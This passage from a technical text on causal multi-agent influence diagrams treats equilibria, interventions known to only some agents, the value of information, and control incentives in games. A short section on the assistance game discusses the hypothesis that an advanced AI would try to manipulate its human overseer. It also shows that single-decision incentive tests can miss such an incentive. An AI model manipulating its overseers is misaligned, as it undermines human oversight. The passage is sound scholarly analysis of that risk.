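A set of answers can also be empty, because a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies. These are the policies used so far, in which an agent randomises separately at each decision. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. With a mixed policy, an agent draws a complete plan at random before the game and follows it, so its choices at different decisions can be correlated.

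Whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists depends on what agents remember. An agent has perfect recall if, at each decision, it knows all its earlier actions and everything it knew when it took them. For any mixed policy of such an agent, some behavioural policy produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities. An equilibrium in behavioural policies therefore exists if all agents have perfect recall.

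A weaker condition, that every agent has sufficient recall, is enough to guarantee that the game has at least one subgame perfect Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph for its own decision rules has no cycles. For a game with one agent, this is the same as solubility.

Sufficient recall doesn't make behavioural policies as flexible as mixed ones. Suppose an agent sees a coin and chooses left or right, then remembers this action but not the coin when it makes a second choice. If its payoff depends only on its two actions, it has sufficient recall. With a mixed policy, it could sometimes go left first on both heads and tails, but go left again only if the coin landed heads. It can't do this with a behavioural policy, because after going left it no longer knows how the coin landed. An equilibrium in behavioural policies still exists,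 since the agent gains nothing from such a pattern.

The guarantee fails if an agent's own decisions rely on each other in a loop. Hammond and colleagues adapt a counterexample that works like this game. Player 1 lays down two coins but forgets which face the first one shows before placing the second. Player 2 sees neither coin and guesses heads or tails. If the coins show different faces, player 2 wins 2 from player 1, whatever the guess. If they show the same face, player 2 wins 1 from player 1 for guessing it and loses 1 to player 1 otherwise.

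We can show in three steps that there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies:

1. Player 2 must randomise. If player 2 always guessed heads, player 1 would show two tails, and player 2 would do better by guessing tails. The same argument applies if player 2 always guesses tails.
2. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if two heads and two tails are equally likely. Let player 1 show heads with probability p on the first coin and p′ on the second. Then pp′ = (1 − p)(1 − p′), which gives p + p′ = 1.
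3. The coins then match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Player 1 breaks even on average when they match and loses 2 when they don't, so player 1 expects to lose at least 1. But always showing two heads or always showing two tails would at least break even, since player 2 can't guess both faces more than half the time. Player 1 would therefore switch.

A mixed policy solves the problem. Before the game, player 1 picks "two heads" or "two tails" with equal probability and sticks to it. If player 2 guesses at random, both players break even and neither can gain by changing policy.

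Agents can also coordinate through a correlated equilibrium, in which an outside source of randomness sends them recommendations and no agent can gain by disobeying. In the coin game, the source could pick a face at random and recommend it to player 1 for both coins. Fox uses mixed policies and two types of correlated equilibrium to solve MAIDs with forgetful agents and with absent-minded agents, which can't tell whether they have already made a decision.

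Mixed policies add dependences that the original graph doesn't contain. One can represent the random plan as an extra parent shared by both of player 1's decisions, but this can change which decision rules are relevant to each other. As a result, a game may have no subgame perfect equilibrium even in mixed policies.

To show this, Hammond and colleagues add two more players to their counterexample. In the coin game, player 4 tries to guess the second coin after seeing a report about the first one. Player 3 decides whether the report is true or reversed, and player 4 doesn't see this decision. In the original graph, the two coins are independent, so the report is useless and player 3's rule isn't relevant to player 4. The game therefore has one subgame for true reports and another for reversed ones. But in the only mixed equilibrium of the coin game, the coins always match. Player 4 should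 then believe the report in one subgame and disbelieve it in the other, and no single decision rule can do both.

### Changes that only some agents know about

At the two extremes, every agent knows about a change (a pre-policy intervention) or none does (a post-policy intervention). Mishra and colleagues allow each agent to know about a different set of changes. For example, a worker may have another job offer that the firm hasn't heard about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about.

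They build all changes to a game from four primitive interventions:

- replacing the distribution of an object-level variable, possibly with new parents;
- replacing a mechanism variable's value or rationality relation;
- adding an object-level variable;
- removing an object-level variable.

Mishra and colleagues proved that these four operations are sound and complete, meaning that any combination of them is a valid intervention and every intervention is such a combination. The proof of completeness is simple, since one can add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one and attach the new rationality relations. The theorem does not guarantee that a change can be expressed in few steps.

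In this framework, the kind of variable an intervention changes does not determine who knows about it, so agents can respond to a change in an object-level variable if they know about it. Such a change can also alter the arrows between mechanisms. If someone forces the worker to attend university, temperament no longer affects education, and the firm's best policy no longer depends on the worker's rule. Hiding the worker's education from the firm also removes that dependence.

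Mishra and colleagues call an intervention incentive invariant if it leaves the pattern of arrows between mechanisms unchanged. They measure an arrow's robustness by the smallest number of object-level variables one must intervene on to remove it.

To predict the result when agents know different things, one arranges the primitive interventions in a sequence in which each agent's version of the game appears at some stage. This is always possible, because the sequence can undo one agent's changes before making another's. At each stage, the algorithm finds an equilibrium and fixes the policies of the agents who believe they are playing that version. If there are several equilibria, it picks one at random, so a single run gives only one of the possible answers. Mishra and colleagues assume that an equilibrium always exists, but with behavioural policies this requires a condition such as sufficient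 recall.

One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Both normally defect, so they serve four years in total. Now suppose someone tells Alice that she and Bob will go free if they both cooperate, but cancels this offer before Bob chooses.

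If the prisoners can't randomise, Alice's version of the game has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mishra and colleagues assume that she is equally likely to follow either, while Bob still defects. The expected total is then (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 years, so an offer of leniency leads to more time in prison. This result depends on how Alice chooses between the equilibria. Even a slight risk of Bob defecting would make defection better for her, so mutual cooperation isn't trembling-hand perfect. If that equilibrium is excluded, the total is still four years.

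The framework can also represent commitment, in which one agent (the leader) binds itself to a policy before the other (the follower) chooses. The table lists the payoffs, with the leader's first, for an example that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier work.

| Leader | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays top, the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3.

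The leader can do better still by committing to randomise. If it plays top with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so right is at least as good when p ≤ 2/3. If the follower plays right, the leader expects 3 + p, which reaches 11/3 at p = 2/3. The follower is indifferent there, so the leader needs it to break the tie in the leader's favour, but the leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes by choosing p slightly below 2/3.

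If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left, and the leader gets only 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2, which is the payoff from top.) The leader therefore benefits from this commitment only if the follower knows about it.

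## Value of information when other agents react

The value of an observation depends on who knows about it, just as a commitment helps a leader only if the follower knows about it. If the observation is open, every agent learns of the new information link before choosing a policy. If it is secret, only the observing agent knows about the link, and the others keep their old policies.

Suppose we add a link X → D to a game, where agent i decides at D. Let π be an equilibrium of the original game and π′ an equilibrium of the game with the link. The open value of X to agent i is

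EUᵢ(π′) − EUᵢ(π),

and its secret value is

max over π̂ᵢ of EUᵢ(π̂ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − EUᵢ(π),

where the policy π̂ᵢ can use the link.

The secret value is the single-agent value of information with the other agents' policies held fixed. It is never negative, because agent i can always keep the old policy. The open value also includes the effect of the other agents' reactions, which can be positive or negative. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* describes how a firm that investigates one part of its environment, such as the market, may change another part, its competitors.

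If there are several equilibria before or after the link is added, there is an open value for each pair of one equilibrium before and one after. Adding the link can also change the payoffs of agents who don't observe anything new.

### Watching a competitor

The earlier example of two manufacturers, in which the price is 12 minus total output, is a Cournot duopoly. The follower's profit fell from 16 to 9 when it could see the leader's output. To see why, suppose the leader produces q₁ and the follower produces q₂. The follower then earns q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2.

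The leader can count on this reply, so its profit is q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 6. It then earns 18, 2 more than when the firms choose simultaneously. For the follower, the observation has an open value of −7 and a secret value of 0.

These figures assume subgame perfect equilibrium. Under plain Nash equilibrium, an empty threat by the follower can keep both profits at 16.

Other empty threats lead to very different profits. Suppose the follower gives its best reply if the leader produces exactly q, and otherwise floods the market with 12 units, making the product worthless. The leader can't profit from any other output, so this is a Nash equilibrium for every q from 0 to 12. The follower earns 36 if q is 0 and nothing if q is 12, so the open value of the observation can be anything from −16 to +20. Only the refinement narrows it to −7.

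### Letting the firm see temperament

In the job market game, the firm's expected payoff is 1/2 in all three families of equilibria. If the firm can openly observe the worker's temperament as well as education, it hires hard workers and rejects lazy ones, which raises its expected payoff to 3/2. The worker no longer needs a degree, so a hard worker gets 5 and a lazy one gets 0, for an expected payoff of 5/2.

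The firm gains 1 whichever equilibrium the players started in. The worker loses 5/2 if nobody attended university before, 3/2 if some did and 1 if everyone did. Under plain Nash equilibrium, the firm can also threaten to reject hard workers without a degree. Hard workers then attend university, and the worker's expected payoff falls to 2, but the firm still gets 3/2.

Observing education is worth nothing to the firm in equilibrium. If the firm couldn't observe it, no worker would attend, and the firm would hire everyone and still get 1/2. Yet education passes the d-separation test, and observing it would be worth 1 to the firm if only hard workers attended.

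The next table splits the open value into the secret value and the effect of the other agents' reactions. It includes the card game and the market study from the earlier section on rivals.

| Observation | Secret value | Effect of reactions | Open value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sees the card | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Leading firm sees the market study | 1 | −5/11 | 6/11 |
| Follower sees the leader's output | 0 | −7 | −7 |
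| Employer sees temperament | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value an observation would have in secret, with the other agents unaware of it, is a poor guide to the size of their reaction. The follower loses the most from an observation that would be worthless in secret.

### Noisy observation

Many observations are unreliable, so an analyst may want to know the effect of making one slightly more or less reliable. Bertschinger and colleagues study this using MAIDs. Their main example is a simplified duopoly in which each firm has two actions, L and R. Payoffs are listed with the leader's first.

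| Leader | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| R | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's action, its best reply is to copy it. The leader then gets 5 from L and 4 from R, so it plays L and the follower gets 2. If the follower sees nothing, R is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play R and each get 4.

Suppose the follower receives a signal that is wrong with a small probability ε. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed that any such noise, however small, eliminates the equilibrium in which the leader always plays L. A follower who was certain of L would treat a signal of R as an error and play L anyway, so the leader could switch to R and get 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to play R.

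For small ε, a mixed equilibrium remains close to the old outcome. The leader plays L with probability 1 − ε. The follower plays L after a signal of L and randomises after a signal of R, which is equally likely to be true or false. The payoffs are

- 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε) for the leader;
- 2 + ε for the follower.

With a 10% error rate, the leader gets 4.875 and the follower 2.1. More noise helps the follower because it makes the leader less able to exploit being watched.

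This equilibrium exists only for error rates up to 25%. Above that rate, both firms play R, and the follower's payoff jumps from at most 2.25 to 4.

### Differential value of information

Comparing two separate games leaves open which equilibria to compare. Bertschinger and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from one equilibrium and following it while they change the game by a tiny amount.

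This requires policies that vary smoothly, whereas a best response can jump from one action to another. They therefore use quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes remain possible. At each decision, an agent chooses action d after observations pa(D) with probability

π(d | pa(D)) = exp(β E[u | d, pa(D)]) / Σ exp(β E[u | d′, pa(D)]),

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. Each agent's expected utilities take the other agents' mistakes into account. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. At β = 10, an action worth 1 more than another is about 22,000 times as likely, but one worth only 0.1 more is 2.7 times as likely.

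The method also needs a measure of the amount of information. One candidate is mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(y | x) / P(y)],

which measures how far, on average, seeing X changes the probabilities of Y. This depends on how the agents behave. If the leader always plays L, the signal carries no information about its action, however reliable the signal is. For their duopoly experiments, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore use channel capacity, the highest mutual information that the signal could carry for any behaviour by the leader. A perfectly reliable signal about two actions has a capacity of one bit.

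Let θ be the list of the game's parameters, such as error rates, f(θ) the amount of information and V(θ) an agent's expected utility. For a small change δθ, the differential value of information is

⟨grad V, δθ⟩ / ⟨grad f, δθ⟩.

The differential value is the change in utility divided by the change in information. In the mixed equilibrium above with a 10% error rate, a small increase in ε raises the follower's payoff by 1 and lowers capacity by 3.17 bits per unit of ε. The differential value for the follower is therefore about −0.32 per bit. For the leader it is about +0.49 per bit.

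### What the general theorem shows

Bertschinger and colleagues proved that some small change reduces information and benefits a given agent, as long as grad V and grad f are non-zero and don't point in exactly the same direction. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and subtracting the gradient of f from that of V gives a direction that raises V and lowers f. They conclude that almost every game allows such a change, because the two gradients rarely line up exactly.

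In one of the paper's examples, a car repair chain buys a more accurate test of job applicants' knowledge, with a guarantee that the new test is less noisy. The chain may end up worse off and still have no claim under the guarantee.

But the theorem also applies to a single agent, so it isn't specific to strategic reactions. In another of their examples, an agent can take a risk that gains 1 in a good state and loses 2 in a bad one, or play safe and get 0. The states are equally likely, and the agent sees a noisy signal of the state. Suppose the signal is wrong 20% of the time in both states. An agent that takes the risk only after a good signal expects 0.2. If we cut the error rate in the bad state to 10% but raise it in the good state to 35%, the mutual information between signal and state falls from 0.28 to 0.25 bits. Yet the agent now expects 0.225, because it takes the risk less often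 in the bad state, where it would lose 2.

The statistician David Blackwell instead compared signals by garbling, which means adding noise to an existing signal. His theorem says that a single agent never benefits from garbling. The change in the last example isn't garbling, because garbling can't produce stronger evidence for the good state than the original signal could. The change made a good signal 6.5 times as likely in the good state as in the bad one, up from 4 times. Garbling is also the better comparison for information links, since removing a link amounts to garbling the signal completely. In the duopoly, raising the error rate equally for both actions is garbling, and the follower can benefit from it only because there is another agent.

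### When everyone prefers less information

Bertschinger and colleagues also give a condition for a small change to reduce information and benefit every player. Some small change must benefit all players. If one does, a change that also reduces information exists if and only if grad f isn't a weighted sum of the players' utility gradients with non-negative weights. If it were such a sum, any small change that benefited every player would also increase information. The condition usually holds if the game has more parameters than players and the players' interests aren't directly opposed.

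They tested it on the duopoly with β = 10 and separate error rates for the two actions. They found several equilibria when the noise was low. In the one most favourable to the leader, both firms could gain from a suitable reduction in capacity at every noise level they examined. Both could gain from an increase only in a small region of error rates, which includes 5% for L and 35% for R. In the next equilibrium, no reduction in capacity could benefit both firms.

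The joint gains depend on the firms making mistakes. Let ε_L and ε_R be the error rates for L and R, and let r = ε_L/(1 − ε_R). In the matching equilibrium with fully rational firms, the leader gets 5 − r/(1 − r) and the follower gets 2 + r/(1 + r). As r rises, the leader's payoff falls and the follower's rises, so any change in noise that helps one hurts the other. The leader can still gain from a signal with less capacity. If ε_L falls from 10% to 8% and ε_R rises from 10% to 20%, capacity drops from 0.53 to about 0.43 bits, but the leader's payoff rises from 4.875 to 4.889.

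A larger change in information can leave all players worse off even when they are rational, as a version of Braess's paradox shows. Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either A or B. The roads Start–A and B–End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers using that road. The roads A–End and Start–B always take 45 minutes each. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

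A new road from A to B takes 4 minutes. If it is open and everyone knows it, all drivers take the route Start–A–B–End, and the trip takes 40 + 4 + 40 = 84 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to their old route.

Now suppose the new road is open on only 10% of days. A driver who tries it without knowing whether it is open expects a trip of about 66.5 minutes, counting the wasted detour on most days, so nobody tries it and the trip still takes 65 minutes. If every driver gets a reliable report each morning on whether the road is open, the average trip rises to 0.1 × 84 + 0.9 × 65 = 66.9 minutes, so the report makes every driver worse off even though it concerns only a chance event.

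In this version of the paradox, the drivers lose by gaining information rather than a road. Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that the two kinds of gain are formally equivalent. More information gives an agent more policies to choose from, and any enlargement of an agent's set of policies can be represented as extra information.

More information can hurt players even when a game has only one equilibrium, so the harm doesn't depend on their moving to a worse one. *Imperfect Information, Social Norms, and Beliefs in Networks* (Rapanos, Sommer and Zenou, 2019) studies such a game, in which offenders don't know their chance of being caught and don't want to commit much more or less crime than their associates. Giving one offender more private information can raise, lower or leave unchanged that offender's expected payoff, and a public signal can make offenders worse off.

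Making information cheaper can also harm the player who buys it. In *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player pays for a chance of becoming fully informed. In one of the games, lowering the price of this chance reduces the player's equilibrium payoff because the rival chooses a safe action more often.

Someone who holds information that agents would rather not have can gain power over them. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, called a maven, who can influence a game by choosing what to reveal to the players. In the card game, openly telling player 1 the colour lowers each player's payoff by 1. A dealer who could credibly threaten this could charge each player almost 1 for staying silent.

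### Secret observation

Information can't hurt an agent if the others don't react to it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the usual examples of information hurting a player are misleading because they compare equilibria of two different games. Neyman instead compared two situations within one larger game and proved that if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.

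We can apply this idea to the card game by letting chance decide whether player 1 sees the card, without telling player 2 the result. Player 2 must use the same policy in both cases, so player 1 can do at least as well after seeing the card as without seeing it. If the chance of seeing it is 10%, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 gets 6 after seeing the card and 3 otherwise. If the chance is 60%, player 2 always copies, and player 1 gets 2 either way.

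But player 1 would get 3 if peeking were impossible, so player 2's suspicion can hurt player 1 even when player 1 hasn't looked. Neyman's comparison is right for an agent deciding whether to look secretly, but an agent deciding whether to install a visible camera is choosing between two games.

### Games of pure conflict

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and player 1 gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. This payoff is

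max over π₁ of min over π₂ of EU₁(π₁, π₂).

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) explain in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* that extra information for player 1 enlarges the set of policies π₁ and leaves player 2's set unchanged, so the maximum over π₁ can't fall. Even if player 2 reacts, player 1 can guarantee at least the old payoff by ignoring the information.

*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* extends the result to games in which both players have private information. In *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, Peski (2008) used garbling of each player's information to characterise when one information structure is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game.

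The guarantee covers information that only one player receives. Lehrer and Rosenberg give an example with two equally likely states, in which each player chooses A or B. In state 1, player 1 gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. In state 2, player 1 gets 1 if both make the same choice and 0 otherwise.

- If neither knows the state, player 1 chooses A with probability 1/3 and expects 1/3.
- If only player 1 knows it, player 1 chooses A in state 1 and B in state 2, and expects 1/2.
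- If both know it, player 2 avoids A in state 1, so player 1 gets 0 there and 1/2 in state 2. The average is 1/4.

A private message therefore gains player 1 1/6, while a public announcement costs player 1 1/12.

Lehrer and Rosenberg proved that when only one player in a zero-sum game receives information, any pattern of payoffs can occur as long as finer information never lowers that player's payoff. In a companion paper, *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (2003), they showed that Blackwell's ranking of signals also holds in long repeated zero-sum games in which only one player receives a signal.

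### Games of common interest

If all agents have the same payoff, more information can't lower the best payoff they can reach together, because they can still use their old policies. The best policy profile is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by deviating, everyone would gain, and the profile wouldn't be the best.

Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) proved a more general version that replaces identical payoffs with a weaker condition. With the additional information, one achievable combination of payoffs must be at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. They also proved a converse, that for any set of achievable payoffs without such a combination, one can construct a game in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information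 to every equilibrium with more.

The guarantee applies to the best equilibrium, which agents may not reach. Suppose two friends each get 2 if they meet at a café, 1 if they meet at a station and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. If they switch from the café to the station after a new observation, each loses 1, even though their interests coincide.

Two games with the same graph can differ in whether they are pure conflict or common interest, because these are properties of the payoffs. A graphical test therefore can't determine whether either guarantee applies. The number of states and messages can also matter. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a receiver who learns something before another player sends a message. In one class of these games with two actions, learning more can hurt the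 receiver only if there are at least four states and three messages.

### Ignorable information

Researchers originally removed useless information links from MAIDs to make the games easier to solve. Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable if, whatever the model's parameters and the other decision rules, the agent has an optimal decision rule that doesn't use it. Their test is the same d-separation test that identifies nonrequisite observations for a single agent.

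If every agent has sufficient recall, ignorable links can be removed one after another, and every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game will also be one of the original game. To see why, suppose an agent could gain by deviating from such an equilibrium in the original game. With sufficient recall, we can construct a best response one decision at a time, choosing a rule at each decision that ignores the removed links. This policy would also be available in the smaller game, so the agent could gain by deviating there too, and the profile wouldn't have been an equilibrium of that game.

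The test can leave links that the players don't need. In one example, a film star and a robot choose between two restaurants at the same time. The robot wants to be where the star is, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign, although neither cares. Neither can safely ignore the sign, because the other might use it to choose, so the test removes neither link. But if both players ignore the sign, neither gains by starting to use it, so removing both links together is safe.

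Milch and Koller therefore propose starting with no information links and adding back only those that some agent could use. In an extended version of the road game, every landowner can see all the buildings to the north. Removing links one at a time doesn't help, because each owner might need to know what the owner across the road has seen. Starting with no links leaves each decision with at most three observations, or 27 possible combinations of values, however long the road is.

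A smaller game may lack some of the original game's equilibria, including good ones. In another example, the star wants the restaurant with the better food but doesn't know which it is. The robot knows, but wants only to eat where the star eats. The star sees the robot's choice before choosing. In one equilibrium, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows, so both get what they want.

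The quality of the food is ignorable for the robot, because it doesn't affect whether a star who follows the robot will end up at the same restaurant. But if we remove the information link from food quality to the robot's decision, the star can no longer learn anything about the food from the robot's choice. If both restaurants are equally likely to be better, the star now gets the better food only half the time. The original equilibrium depended on the robot using the information, even though it had no reason of its own to do so.

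### What remains of the d-separation test

If an observation fails the test, meaning that it is nonrequisite, its secret value is zero by the single-agent soundness theorem. If all agents have sufficient recall, every existing equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the link is added, so zero is one of the possible open values for every agent.

It may not be the only one. Suppose the robot doesn't know which restaurant is better, and the star chooses at random. Each of them succeeds half the time. If the robot then openly learns which one is better, they can move to the equilibrium in which the star follows the robot, and both always succeed. With a payoff of 1 for success, the robot gains 1/2 from an observation that fails the test.

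An agent can also lose from such an observation. In a variant of the example, the star can stay at home for a payoff of 0.6, or eat out for a payoff of 1 at the better restaurant and 0 at the other. The robot gets 1 if the star stays at home and 0 otherwise. If the robot knows nothing about the food, the star stays at home and the robot gets 1. If the robot openly learns which restaurant is better, there is a new equilibrium in which it goes there and the star follows. The robot then gets 0 and can't do better, because the star would follow it to the other restaurant too. The food still has no direct connection to the robot's utility, so the link fails the test, but the link's open value can be −1.

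An observation that passes the test can have positive, negative or zero open value. It may pass only because another agent could base a decision on it, as with the prettier sign, even if that agent would have no reason to do so in equilibrium. The single-agent completeness proof doesn't settle such cases because it relies on setting a chance variable's probabilities freely, while a rival's decision rule also has to be a best response.

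The mechanised graph can still guarantee in some cases that the open value isn't negative. Suppose agent i makes only the decision D, and the mechanised graph with the new link has no arrow from Π_D to any other agent's decision rule. The others' best responses then don't depend on how agent i uses the observation, so they can keep their old policies. With those policies, the open value equals the secret value, which can't be negative. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the job market game, it fails when the firm observes temperament, because the worker's rule depends on the firm's, but the firm still gains 1.

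## Control and response incentives at equilibrium

Researchers have studied the value of information in games for decades, but they have studied the other three incentive concepts much less in that setting. Hammond and colleagues restate the definitions of response and instrumental control incentives in the language of causal games, but only for games with one agent and one decision. They leave the extension to several agents and decisions for future work and call it "by no means trivial". They also leave open whether an incentive must be present in every equilibrium to count or only in some equilibrium, which any extension has to settle. Fox's 2024 thesis, which develops causal games at greater length, has no chapter on incentive criteria.

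In the rest of this section, definitions, tests and proofs without a named source are arguments made here, not published results.

### The assistance game

Hammond and colleagues apply the single-agent tests to one game with two agents. In this assistance game, a human and a robot work on a task and receive the same rewards, but only the human knows the preferences P that determine those rewards, so the robot has to infer P from the human's actions. The game comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed in 2016. At each step t, both agents act in a shared state Sₜ, and their actions lead to a new state and a reward that only the human observes.

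Hammond and colleagues suppose that all the actions have already been taken except the robot's second one. A single decision remains, so the single-agent tests apply:

- The path from P through the human's second action to the robot's decision survives in the minimal reduction, because the human's action is informative about the reward. The robot can therefore have a response incentive on P.
- The robot's decision affects the reward through the next state, S₃, so the robot can have an instrumental control incentive on S₃.

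A designer would want both. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that a response incentive can be desirable when the variable is a shutdown button.

The analysis assumes that the human has already acted, but it works only if the action still varies with P according to a fixed decision rule. An intervention that set the action to a particular value would cut the arrow from P, and the robot could learn nothing from the action.

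A small version of the game shows what this leaves out. A human wants tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses a left or right button. The robot sees which button the human pressed and brings a drink. Both get 1 if it is the drink the human wanted and 0 otherwise.

If the human presses left for tea and right for coffee, the robot's only optimal policy is to follow that code, so it has a response incentive on the human's preference. If the human uses the opposite code, the robot should follow that one instead. In another equilibrium, the human always presses left and the robot always brings tea. Each gets an expected utility of 1/2, neither can gain by changing policy alone, and the robot has no response incentive. An analyst who fixes the human's policy is therefore choosing among these equilibria.

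The simplification also removes the robot's first decision. Everitt and colleagues discuss Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its human overseer, which they interpret as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. In the assistance game, such an incentive would work through the path

robot's first action → S₂ → human's second action → S₃ → reward.

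Once the robot has taken its first action, its only remaining decision comes after everything the human does. The test then can't detect an incentive to influence the human, even if the robot had one at the first step.

### Response incentives in a given equilibrium

For a single agent, a variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. There are at least two ways to adapt this to an equilibrium of a game:

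- A response is **required** if every best reply to the other agents' equilibrium policies responds to the variable.
- A response is **actual** if the policy that the agent plays in the equilibrium responds to the variable.

In the job market game, the worker responds to temperament in only one of the three families of equilibria, where hard workers attend university half the time and lazy workers never do. Even there, the worker doesn't have to respond, because hard workers are indifferent about attending. Never attending is also a best reply, although the profile would then not be an equilibrium.

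The next table compares the two definitions on this example and three earlier ones. The robot in the third row knows which restaurant has the better food, but wants only to eat where the film star eats.

| Agent and variable | Required response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, to temperament | In no equilibrium | In one family of three |
| Player 1, to a card that player 1 can see | In no equilibrium | In every equilibrium |
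| Robot, to the quality of the food | In no equilibrium | In some equilibria |
| Firm that can see temperament, to temperament | In every equilibrium | In every equilibrium |

The definition of a required response is closest to the single-agent one, but it does not count player 1's response to the card as required. This is because player 1 has best replies that ignore the card, even though no equilibrium contains those replies. Such indifference is common in games, because an agent that randomises between two actions must expect the same payoff from both.

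An actual response is therefore the better guide to how agents will behave, though it doesn't show that the agent would lose anything if it stopped responding. An analyst can predict a response that occurs in every equilibrium, as with the card, without knowing which equilibrium the agents will play. If the response occurs only in some equilibria, as with the worker's temperament, the analyst can only say that it might happen.

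The choice of equilibrium also matters for fairness. In the equilibrium where some workers attend university, a lazy worker has no degree and gets the job with probability 4/5. If the same worker had been hard-working, the probability would have been

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 4/5 = 9/10.

The firm's decision is thus counterfactually unfair with respect to temperament, although the firm can't observe it. In the other two families every worker gets the job, so the same firm with the same payoffs treats both types alike. Hammond and colleagues add that, with several agents, one must also ask which agents a process is fair to, and whether fairness to one agent harms another. They knew of no earlier work that applied causal definitions of fairness to games.

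### Instrumental control in a given equilibrium

An instrumental control incentive concerns what an agent can achieve through its own decision in an unchanged game. The other agents have no change to learn about, so it makes sense to hold their policies fixed.

The worker's decision can affect the worker's utility through hiring, because the graph contains the path D₁ → D₂ → U₁. To see whether the incentive is present in a particular equilibrium, we keep the worker's actual education and ask what would happen if the firm made its hiring decision as though the worker had made the other choice:

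- **Nobody attends.** The worker gets 5. If the firm treated the worker as a graduate, it would hire with probability q, and the worker would expect 5q.
- **Some attend.** A lazy worker has no degree and expects 4. If the firm treated this worker as a graduate, the worker would get 5.
- **Everyone attends.** A hard worker gets 4. If the firm treated this worker as a non-graduate, it would hire with probability r, and the worker would expect 5r − 1, which is at most 2.

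The incentive is therefore present in every equilibrium except the one in which nobody attends and q = 1.

The exception is awkward because q describes how the firm would treat graduates in a market that has none. Data on past hiring can't reveal q, and trembling-hand perfection allows every value of it. Two job markets could look identical to an observer, but the worker could have an incentive to influence hiring in only one of them. If an analyst requires the incentive to be present in every equilibrium, this single value of q would be enough to rule it out.

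### What carries over from the single-agent theorems

Suppose agent i makes only one decision, D. If we fix the other agents' equilibrium policies, their decisions become chance variables and the graph stays the same. The soundness theorems that Everitt and colleagues proved then apply to each equilibrium separately:

- If no directed path runs from D through X to one of agent i's utility variables, agent i has no instrumental control incentive on X in any equilibrium.
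- If no directed path runs from X to D after we remove agent i's nonrequisite links, agent i's response to X isn't required in any equilibrium.

The second result doesn't extend to actual responses. The link from the food to the robot's decision is nonrequisite, but the robot responds to the food in some equilibria.

Completeness carries over in a weak form. If a graph passes either test, the single-agent proof gives a model in which the incentive is present. We turn this model into a game by using its tables for the other agents' decisions as their policies and giving those agents constant payoffs. Every policy is then optimal for them, so the profile is an equilibrium as long as agent i plays a best reply.

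This proves only that the incentive is present in some equilibrium of some game, and it relies on agents who don't care what they do. If we require the incentive to be present in every equilibrium, the path test for instrumental control is incomplete. Suppose an applicant submits a form on blue or white paper, and an official sees the colour and then approves or rejects it. The official's payoff depends only on the decision, not on the colour. The graph contains the path

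colour → official's decision → applicant's utility.

If the official is indifferent between approving and rejecting, there is an equilibrium in which the official approves only blue forms, and the applicant can then influence the decision through the colour. But there is always another equilibrium in which the official ignores the colour, so no choice of payoffs on this graph gives the applicant this incentive in every equilibrium.

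A better test first removes all the information links that agents can ignore, using Milch and Koller's method. If every agent has sufficient recall, the smaller game has an equilibrium that is also an equilibrium of the original game. No agent uses the removed links in that equilibrium. So if the smaller graph has no path from D through X to agent i's utility, at least one equilibrium of the original game lacks the instrumental control incentive. If the smaller graph has no path from X to D, agent i doesn't respond to X in at least one equilibrium. The test correctly removes the link from the colour to the official's decision. This argument doesn't show whether the test is complete.

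### Value of control as a comparison of equilibria

When an agent openly takes control of a variable, the other agents may react, so we have to compare the set of payoffs the agent can get in equilibrium before the change with the set after it.

A criterion is too weak if it requires only that some equilibrium after the change be better for the agent than some equilibrium before it. The worker's equilibrium payoffs in the job market game are 7/2, 4 and 5, so this criterion would be met even if nothing changed.

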